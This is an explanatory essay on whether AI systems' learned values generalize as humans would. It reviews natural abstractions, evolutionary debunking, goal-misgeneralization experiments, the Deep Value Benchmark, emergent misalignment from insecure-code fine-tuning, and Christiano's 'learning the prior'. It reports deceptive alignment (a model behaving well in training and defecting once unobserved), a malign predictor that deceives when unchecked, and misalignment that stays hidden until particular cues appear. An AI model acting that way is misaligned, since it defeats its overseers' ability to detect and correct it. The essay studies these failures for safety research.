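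Wentworth is doubtful mainly because values can differ widely between cultures. Two people may share the concept of liberty but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. A network that learned the concept from both of them would represent their disagreement, but that wouldn't determine which side it should take. Sharing human concepts would still help a great deal, because developers could ignore the vast number of possible goals about quantum fields and concentrate on how to weigh familiar things.

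Natural concepts also have unclear boundaries. Filan asked about whales, which people used to call fish. Wentworth answered that a concept is a cluster of similar things, and that a whale belongs at least partly to two clusters. Fish are the more useful comparison for studying a whale's body shape, and other mammals are more useful for studying its genes or metabolism. Many moral disputes are also about edge cases, such as whether an AI system could count as a person. A good world model might contain several ways of drawing that boundary, and the choice between them would depend on what people want to use the category for.

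### Having a concept and being moved by it

In Wentworth's hopeful scenario, a network already has a clear concept of human values when developers train it on human ratings, which are an imperfect stand-in for those values. Using that concept is an easy way to score well, so the network ends up pursuing what people value, even though the ratings alone would not have singled that out.

For this to work, the ratings must be good enough for the network to identify human values but too poor for it to learn how the raters go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's prior favours "what people value" over "what raters approve of" by 1,000 to 1, and that each mistaken rating is nine times as likely under the second rule. Three mistakes multiply the odds of the second rule by 9³ = 729, which leaves the first slightly more likely. A fourth raises the factor to 6,561 and makes the second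 rule more likely, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the outcome worse. Wentworth admits that no amount of data may work. He gives this step a 10–20% chance even if the network has a simple representation of values, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on the post. Wentworth had argued that if a concept is natural, a network is unlikely to end up pursuing only a rough approximation of it. Hubinger answered that a network can learn the concept exactly and keep it in its world model while pursuing a different objective. It could then use what it knows about developers' wishes to behave well in training, and stop when that no longer served its objective. Hubinger thought natural abstractions might even make this more likely, because the concept would appear in the world model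 first and training would still have to connect it to the objective. Wentworth mostly agreed.

So finding the concept inside a network is not enough. Researchers could alter it and see whether the network's choices change, but a deceptive network's choices would change too, because it uses the concept to look good. The test would be informative only when the network has nothing to gain from pleasing anyone.

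### If human judgment settles what is valuable

What a network's prior must track for values to generalize well depends on what values are. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) mentions etiquette, where people's attitudes determine what is correct. If values are like etiquette, a network must agree with people to generalize them well.

It then matters which of people's attitudes count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between AI that follows instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. For example, a smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes, but the smoker may wish they didn't want them, and smoking is against their interests.

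People's first reactions are the easiest judgments to collect, and a network with the human prior would reproduce them. But people change their minds when they learn more or notice that two of their judgments conflict. Reflective equilibrium is the state someone reaches by revising their judgments until they fit together. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if they would judge so in reflective equilibrium. On this view, people can be wrong about their own reasons, and a network that reproduced their first reactions would include those mistakes.

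To test whether a model's answers match people's considered judgments, researchers could record people's first answers to unfamiliar cases, let them learn the relevant facts and hear objections, and then check whether the model had predicted their final answers. They should also vary the order of the cases, because if the order changes people's final answers, there may be no single considered judgment to predict.

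There may also be no consistent set of values that satisfies everything people want. Vaniver, commenting on Wentworth's post, gave the example of a voting rule that meets all of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for fairness. Arrow proved that no such rule can exist, although people feel they can imagine one. Developers would also have to decide whose judgments to use, since some people are sadists, as Dale and Saad point out.

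### If values are natural categories

On this view, whether a network learns the concept of human values depends mostly on how well it models the world. A network with a realistic model of people would learn the concept even if its prior were unlike ours, and a few human judgments would be enough to identify it, as a few pictures are enough to identify "tree". The network would still have to be motivated by the concept. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining human values through evolutionary psychology, so that what we value becomes a scientific question about our species. This is an alternative to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

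*Natural Categories Update* considers an extreme version of the hypothesis, in which a trained network contains every concept that a few words or pictures can convey to someone already familiar with it. As support, it cites textual inversion, which uses a few pictures to point an image generator to a particular object or style. A commenter replied that training on human-made data rewards a network for dividing up the world in ways that are obvious to people. This also applies to most of the networks whose representations seem to converge. The commenter expected systems such as MuZero, which learns games by playing against itself, to be harder to interpret.

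The best evidence for this view would therefore be a similar concept of human values in networks that had observed people but had not learned from their descriptions of what is good. Those observations would have to include more than behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't identify a person's preferences. Researchers would also need cases that distinguish values from things that often accompany them, such as smiles and bank balances. Wentworth adds that we don't yet know what kind of object human values are, so a researcher could look at the right part of a network and not recognise it.

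### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them, even after reflection. If they are right, a network's values will generalize well only when its prior fits the world, including moral facts. Matching human intuitions helps only to the extent that they track those facts, and the evolutionary origin of our intuitions is a reason to doubt that they do.

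Dale and Saad explain this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but it is no longer justified. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It shaped our values but does not track moral truth, so our values are unjustified.

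Street supports the first step with judgments common across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Creatures with such tendencies would have left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill offspring that were not theirs. Street compares relying on evolved values to setting out for Bermuda in a boat steered by the wind and tides, which would get there only by luck.

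A realist might answer that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street replies that our values can be explained more simply without those truths, because caring for children helped the children survive whether or not it was good. She also doesn't think reflection can correct for evolution's influence, since it only tests some of our values against others and evolution has influenced them all. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) also argues that reflection depends on a prior, evolved grasp of moral properties.

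Defenders of the most common reply grant that moral facts did not cause our beliefs. David Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* is one source of the reply. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke, 2020) illustrates it with feeding one's children. Survival is good, so feeding children is good because it helps them survive. Evolution favoured parents who believed that feeding their children was good, because the belief led them to feed them. Survival therefore links the belief to the moral fact, and the belief could not easily have been false.

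This seems to assume what it should prove, since it starts from the claim that survival is good. Korman and Locke don't accept that criticism, because we also have to rely on perception and memory without independent proof that they work. Their own objection is that a belief loses its support once we admit that the facts play no part in explaining it. Someone who believes a Magic 8-Ball about who has a crush on them should drop the belief when they realise it is only a toy. Korman and Locke conclude that realists need an account in which moral facts do explain our moral beliefs.

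Even if the reply works, it works best for judgments about survival and family, and less well for our intuitions about digital minds, which our ancestors never met. Dale and Saad suggest that a bias against such minds could come from the kinds of cooperation possible in ancestral environments.

No instrument detects moral facts, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a network had found them. Agreement between reasoners with very different origins would be suggestive, but today's language models all learned from human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even knowing the moral facts might not be enough. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that factual knowledge of what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

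Street avoids the problem by concluding that values depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad reply that evolutionary arguments can still matter if they do. For example, someone might believe that wasting food is always wrong but would give up the belief after learning how it evolved. If considered judgment is the standard for moral beliefs, this one is mistaken even though no independent moral fact contradicts it.

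A capable AI will come across these arguments too, and its response will be a case of value generalization. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial. They warn that an AI that never met such arguments in training could change its values after release. Training it on examples is also risky, because an AI might correctly learn to reject favouritism towards our own species as a product of tribal instincts, then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They would rather AIs changed their values too little than too much, as long as people can correct them later, because one wrong change could make a powerful and otherwise safe system dangerous.

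## Experiments on how learned values extend to new situations

Dale and Saad worry about AIs whose values change after release. A simpler failure is that an AI never learns the values its developers meant to teach it. Researchers have deliberately produced this failure in small game-playing agents.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the right end.

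In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with incompetence. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a case of incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot, although it could see its score, and ran up penalties that it would have almost entirely avoided by getting stuck.

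The reward was correct in both experiments, so bad feedback can't explain what the agents learned. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents' inductive bias determined which rule they learned. When just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places, the agents missed the coin far less often. The bias was harder to overcome in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was placed somewhere in an area near the top right corner, and agents kept heading for the corner unless that area was quite large.

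Each CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted how much reward was still to come. In the test levels, the critic predicted a high reward near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. That prediction was false, so the prior did not match reality in this case. The actor had learned a slightly different rule from the same games as the critic. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 tests, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

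The actor's choice of destination is evidence about whether it agrees with people, since the designers wanted it to get the coin. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who play CoinRun already know what coins are for in games, while the agents had only their initial prior and what they learned from these levels.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain the information that separates that goal from the right one. In another game from Shah and colleagues, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. Shields gave protection but no points. Agents trained on 25-step games, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. They also collected some apples, so their goal lay between the intended one and collecting only shields. Agents trained on 100-step games had seen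 what happens without monsters and behaved correctly.

An agent can also create the new situation itself, as Byrnes feared. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. As it got better, it cut down nearly every tree, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long time with almost no reward. In a version where the trees could permanently stop growing back, it drove them extinct and could not recover. Feedback from the environment corrected the agent's goal in the first version, but only because the program kept supplying the right reward and the damage was reversible.

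*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to evaluate those results. If the evaluations are biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the agent gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

### Why an agent preferred the yellow gem

The agents' preference can also look more human than it is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is easy to interpret as a preference for colour over shape.

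Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to check this. They first found that the original game shrank its pictures so much that lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when choosing between the yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

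The reason is probably how computers store colour. A picture reaches the agent as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents relying on the red channel chose the gem, which stands out there, while those relying on the green channel chose the line. In a version with black backgrounds, agents' choices between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else must have mattered too.

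People aren't consciously aware of separate colour channels, so "colour over shape" may describe these agents using a distinction the agents don't make. This is evidence that the agents' priors don't match human intuitions, though the game is very simple and real photographs rarely contain such pure colours. Chance also affects what agents learn. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one stayed highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

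A language model's learned prior does not always lead it to generalize as a person would. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. The prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" Few people would conclude from the examples that they should ask a question even when every number is given. However, Gopher is an old model, and a mistake on an arithmetic task reveals little about how a model would extend a value.

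### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the logic of the CoinRun experiment to values. A language model reads about a fictional user's choices between AI assistants. If the user always picks an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally, either the value or the style could explain every choice. The test then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally.

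The benchmark uses eleven values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, such as honesty and correcting past errors, and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as frequent and minimal feedback. The researchers combined values and features in 400 ways across eight fields, including healthcare and law. For each combination, they showed each model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices and asked ten test questions at each of these numbers, for a total of 12,000 questions per model.

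On average, the models followed the value in 30% of their answers, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families.

| Smaller model | Followed the value | Larger model | Followed the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | Llama 3 70B | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | GPT-4.1 | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | GPT-4o | 25% |
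| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | GPT-4.1 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% |

The larger model followed the value less often in three of the five pairs, and larger models did so slightly less often overall. Results varied more by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their explanations often mentioned the surface feature.

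The models also tended to agree with each other. Two models that each independently followed the value 30% of the time would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of questions, but the average pair agreed on 74%. So the preference for surface features was not just noise, and much of its cause seems to be shared across the models.

### Whether the surface feature is a fair reading

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their materials with people in three studies. In the first, 28 people rated whether pairs of options differed in a deep value or a shallow preference. Their ratings matched the researchers' intended classification 91% of the time, excluding undecided answers and surface features left out of the benchmark. Another 13 people rated how widely the surface preferences applied and how evenly people would be split on them. In the second study, 20 people read that a user preferred one value to another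 and predicted which assistant the user would choose. In 91% of 200 trials, they picked the assistant with the preferred value. In the third, 21 people matched descriptions of assistants to the values and features they were meant to show, and were right in 98% of 210 trials.

These studies show that people can recognise the values and find it reasonable to predict choices from them. But the participants never had to infer a user's value from that user's past choices, so we can't tell whether people would score above 30% on the test the models took.

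One of the benchmark's examples suggests that they might not. A user repeatedly chooses legal assistants that avoid causing harm and send frequent updates over ones that correct past errors and send few updates. In the test, the user can have an assistant that avoids harm but sends few updates, or one that corrects errors and sends frequent updates. A sensible reader might well pick the second. Most people want an assistant both to avoid harm and to correct its errors, so a consistent preference between those two would be unusual, but people often differ in how many updates they like.

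In other cases, the value is the more plausible explanation for a person's choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues also describe a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments at length, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. Few people would conclude that the patient wants a family doctor for every illness.

The number of examples made almost no difference. The models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. By Bayes' theorem, adding examples doesn't change the relative odds of two rules that explain them equally well, so the 30% may be a fairly direct measurement of the models' learned prior for this kind of question. On this reading, the low score doesn't mean the models failed to learn from the examples.

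The average rose only to 33% when the researchers told the models to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, and this result is harder to excuse. The models could recognise the values, since they scored 95% and 99% on the second and third human studies, where the prompt named the values. They seem to have struggled to infer which value explained the choices, and people might struggle with that too.

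Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and think differences between models may be more informative than the raw rate. Because the user is fictional, there is no fact about what they would have chosen, so the benchmark can't measure fit to the world. It measures agreement with people only indirectly, since it relies on the researchers' view of how people would generalize. Giving people the same questions would test that agreement properly. The nine models are also old by now. The newest is GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

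### From insecure code to hostile answers

A model that prefers the surface feature generalizes too narrowly from its examples, at least by the researchers' standard. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case where models generalized much too broadly. They fine-tuned language models on conversations in which an assistant responds to coding requests by writing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, now known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

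Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so the change was not a side effect of training on code. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational did not have it either, even though those models also learned to produce security holes. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's reasons for producing them.

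Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident, and that most later work has continued to treat it as unexpected. This is slight evidence that neural network priors differ from human intuitions, since the people who knew these systems best had not expected them to generalize this way.

The effect has since appeared in many other settings, including training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, and reinforcement learning in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. How often a model misbehaves depends on the model and the data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers to Betley's eight general questions were both coherent and misaligned.

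### Why the bad behaviour spreads

One explanation for emergent misalignment, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This can't fully explain it, because Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training.

Another explanation is that broad misbehaviour is simpler. If every training example is about medicine, "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" fit equally well, but the second rule needs an exception. If that exception took, say, ten bits to describe, a prior that halves a rule's probability with each extra bit would favour the broad rule by about 1,000 to 1. Anna Soligo and colleagues have argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce in a model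 than narrow misalignment. Pope expected the same bias towards simple rules to help honesty spread, but it would spread whatever conduct the examples show, good or bad.

The best-known explanation is that the model infers a familiar kind of character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that language models pick up patterns of behaviour from their training text and can act like different types of people, some helpful and some careless or misleading. Training on bad code would then strengthen a villainous character the model had already learned.

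Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They strengthened features one at a time in the original, well-behaved model to see what each did. One feature pushed the model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. In the pretraining text, it responded most to quotes from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a new character to play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* therefore calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

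As well as a stronger villain feature, the misaligned models in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* had other features that had become weaker. Strengthening some of these again made the models behave well. For many of the most effective features, weakening them in a healthy model did little to corrupt it.

Li and colleagues think the idea of an evil character explains too little. They collected 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100. The misbehaviour was broad, but answers were more harmful when the question had been closer to the training examples. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged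 −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

This correlation is less impressive than it looks because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. It also comes from the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest, although the correlation held across many layers. The harm scores are rough too, since they correlated only 0.60 with a person's scores.

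Format mattered as well as content. The researchers rewrote the bad medical advice as small pieces of code and the insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. Misalignment fell after both rewrites, by about half on average. The drop after rewriting code as advice is hard to explain if only closeness to ordinary questions matters, because advice about code looks more like an ordinary question than code does.

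Li and colleagues also compared how training on different datasets changes a model's internal activity. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice changed it in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means the same direction), but the changes from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets simply strengthened the same evil character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

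Their last argument rests on a comparison between fine-tuned models and ordinary ones prompted to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harm fell with distance, with an average correlation of −0.75 on a broader set of questions. The average for the prompted models was −0.08, which suggests that a prompt changes the whole character while fine-tuning does not. But the prompted models varied widely. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, the latter about the same as after fine-tuning. A supporter of the persona explanation could also answer that a model may have a villainous persona but adopt it mainly in conversations like those where it learned to do so. The results do count against the idea of a single character that takes over everywhere.

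### Human-like, alien or copied

Emergent misalignment looks quite human in one respect. Someone who discovers that a programmer has secretly put security holes in customers' code will suspect that the programmer is untrustworthy in other matters, and will drop the suspicion on learning that the code was for a security class. The models' behaviour changed in the same way between the main experiment and the educational control. But the model starts to behave like the programmer instead of drawing a conclusion about him, as a person would.

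The character's content seems to come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched four open models for features that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens, and found ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening features returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

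Other results are hard to reconcile with a human prior. Anders Woodruff found that fine-tuning a model to express unpopular tastes could cause emergent misalignment. In one example, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. People may find this odd, but they wouldn't expect the speaker to be dangerous. Li and colleagues also added one or a few random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of Betley's questions, which leaves the meaning almost unchanged. Across the versions of a question, the average harm score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model, though such additions wouldn't change a person's moral judgment.

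The most plausible reading is that the models learned a set of characters from human text, along with many of the associations people have about them, but apply them in ways that people would not. The learned prior may track reality rather well, if reality means the training text, because documents in which someone does one malicious thing probably contain other malicious acts. It also matches human intuitions about what villains are like, though not about when to act like one.

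Developers may also miss the problem when they test for it. In 2026 Jan Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, a model can seem fixed until particular cues appear in the conversation.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) varied how human-like a learner's prior was, which none of the experiments above did. This makes it the most direct test of whether value generalization depends on agreement with people.

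The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Ask the police officer for directions to get home". People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, loyalty and how enjoyable it would be, with 20 people per scale. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to each other. They also got similarity ratings for the same pairs from language models.

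A simple learning program then had to discover one of the ten values by trial and error, in a bandit task. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of that action. It could learn about only 25 of the actions, and in a second phase it chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The program extended what it had learned using a language model's similarity ratings, which stayed fixed throughout.

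A small case from the paper's theory shows why the ratings matter. Suppose the learner knows people's ratings y₀ and y₁ of two actions, measured from a neutral point of zero. If a new action is equally similar to both, the predicted rating is

ŷ = c_g (y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_p),

where c_g is the new action's similarity to the known ones, c_p is their similarity to each other, and σ² is an action's similarity to itself. Say the learner has found that stealing a coin rates −40 and refusing to pay a taxi rates −30, and that σ² = 1 and c_p = 0.2. If it regards stealing candy as fairly similar to both (c_g = 0.6), it predicts −35 and avoids it. If it sees little similarity (c_g = 0.1), it predicts about −6 and may well try it. In this kind of learner the similarities are the prior, since they determine which patterns of ratings it expects before it has seen any.

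The table shows how strongly the learner's average reward rose with the agreement between a language model's similarity ratings and people's.

| Value | Correlation while learning | Correlation on new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
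| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarities helped most with new actions, where values have to generalize. As the theory predicts, the similarities between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation rises to 0.77 when only those similarities are counted. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted the language models' ratings towards people's, and the learners improved. This is better evidence of causation than the correlations, because nothing else about the learners changed.

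For a few values, learners with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while learning. Most of these actions scored just under the cutoff of 50, and the same learners took far fewer very bad actions.

Difficulty is the exception in the table, since Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit for it on new actions. They suspect this is because difficulty depends on who is doing the action, so people share less of a standard to match. If so, averaged human similarities should also be a poor guide to values on which people differ. The experiment averaged ratings from English speakers in the United States, so it tests agreement with a typical member of that group.

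To check that human-like similarities are not simply better for everything, the researchers also rewarded learners for choosing actions with long descriptions. During learning, those using similarities based on length earned an average reward of 80, against 70 for those using human similarities. On new actions, the learners with human similarities unexpectedly did slightly better, 48 against 44, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to a few unlucky ways of dividing up the actions. The gap was much larger for morality, where learners with human similarities took about 18 immoral actions in 1,000 steps on new actions, compared with about 438 for those using length.

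This experiment directly concerns agreement with people, because the reward was people's opinion and there was no further fact for the learner to get right. It is also somewhat circular. People may call two actions similar partly because they find both wrong. If so, the human similarity judgments already contained some of the moral judgments the learner had to discover.

The effect was much smaller when large language models chose the actions. Across nine chat models, agreement with people's similarity ratings correlated only weakly with reward (0.10). Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action per run, so there was little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a realistic test of such models needs harder cases. Developers have already trained chat models not to steal from shopkeepers, so the harder cases would have to be ones that such training has not covered.

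## Attempts to give networks a more human prior

Wynn and colleagues helped their learners learn values better by making their initial similarity ratings more like people's. Developers could try something similar on a larger scale by giving a network a more human prior before it learns about values. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for this in *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020). His argument starts from an idealised learner that considers every possible program.

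### Why a very broad prior is not enough

A universal prior gives some weight to every rule that a computer could follow. In the classic version, someone writes a program at random and runs it, so rules with short programs get more weight. Let P(x) be the probability that the universal prior gives to some data x. For any other prior Q that a computer can calculate, there is a constant c above zero such that, for all x,

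P(x) > c Q(x).

The constant does not depend on the data, so a learner with prior P can fall behind a learner with prior Q by at most a fixed total amount. With enough data, the two will make almost the same predictions.

The fixed amount can be large, though. Suppose Q is a sensible human prior that takes 1,000 bits to write as a program, so that c is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and that Q predicts a series of yes-or-no answers perfectly. The universal learner could assign 90% probability to the wrong answer about 300 times in a row without breaking the guarantee. Those errors hardly matter over a billion observations, but the guarantee doesn't protect a developer who has only 200 examples of good conduct.

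Christiano worried about which programs a universal prior favors while data are limited. Some of these programs are themselves priors. He imagined a bad programming language in which people have to type every character ten times. The shortest description of most data would begin with a translator for a better language and continue in that language. An intelligent agent could improve on the prior even more than a translator, because it can work out which worlds are plausible before it sees any data. For example, it could rule out worlds in which nobody would exist to ask the question.

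Suppose, for example, that the data take 100,000 bits to describe directly but 90,000 bits using the agent's better prior, and that describing the agent takes another 4,000 bits. The description that uses the agent totals 94,000 bits, which is 6,000 fewer than the direct description, so it is 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ times as probable under the universal prior.

Such an agent would predict well because this served its own goals, which could be almost anything. Once nobody could check its predictions, it might stop predicting well and do something catastrophic instead. Christiano's other concern was that even an honest predictor might do well only on the kinds of questions that can be tested against the data. AIs that need good answers about what people value would then be at a disadvantage against AIs with simpler goals.

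Christiano said it was unclear how serious these problems would be in practice. He thought the argument applied to neural networks too, because they can represent a very broad range of rules. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a network's simplicity bias favours only some functions with short programs, and gradient descent may never find a short program for an intelligent agent. But Christiano's more basic point, that a network may generalise from its data very differently than a thoughtful person would, doesn't depend on the network finding such a program.

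### Learning the prior

Christiano's remedy, which he called learning the prior, is to have people decide how to extend the data. Suppose developers have a huge set of labelled cases and want labels for new cases of a different kind. Nobody can read all the old cases, so the scheme looks for a background text Z that a person can read in their place. It chooses the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

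where each x is an old case and y is its label. People supply both terms. They judge how plausible the text is, and how likely each label would be if the text were true. Networks learn to imitate these judgments, because people couldn't make millions of them. People then use the best text to label a sample of the new cases, and a final network learns to imitate those labels.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the old photographs is on snow, but some in the new ones are on grass. Text A describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. According to Text B, a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. The table gives invented figures for three old photographs, all labelled "husky".

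| | Text A (wolf-like dog) | Text B (white in lower half) |
|---|---|---|
| How plausible people find the text | 1% | 0.01% |
| Probability of "husky", photograph 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Probability of "husky", photograph 2 | 80% | 95% |
| Probability of "husky", photograph 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −5.29 | −9.36 |

Text B fits the photographs better, but people find it so implausible that text A is still favored by a factor of about 59. Given a photograph of a husky on grass, someone using text A might put the probability of "husky" at 90%, and someone using text B at 5%.

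Text A could still lose this lead. If people using text A kept giving the right label a probability of about 80%, and people using text B kept giving it 95%, another 24 huskies on snow would put text B ahead. A correctly labelled greyhound on snow would count heavily against text B, but the data may not contain one. So the right text has to sound plausible, and people also have to be able to apply it well.

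This is difficult when knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges from calculations on individual pixels. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. A person could then reject a network as implausible if its snow detector could set off the "husky" output without any contribution from ears or fur. However, it isn't clear that such notes could convey everything a network has learned. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls the representation of these background models the central issue.

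The search for Z could also be much harder than ordinary training, because developers can't improve a long text by the small steps that train a network. Christiano wanted Z to be as large as a library so that predictions made with it could be better than a person's. AI systems would debate what Z implies, so that a person could judge without reading it all. Barnes describes the idea as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

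Critics doubted that people could make the required judgments. One commenter wrote that people are bad at judging the probability of even simple statements, which is why we need science, and saw no way to judge a text containing many claims that affect one another. A defender replied that people would only have to say whether a change made the text more or less plausible, and that science mostly supplies evidence, which enters through the second term of the formula. The defender added that people with good AI assistance could adopt a network's prior if they decided it was better than their own.

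That last reply holds only if people can tell when their own prior is worse. The students who overestimated the reigns of pharaohs may not have known that their expectations were wrong. If the old cases included records of real reigns, those records would correct the students' expectations, but nothing in the old cases would correct a mistaken assumption that mattered only in the new ones.

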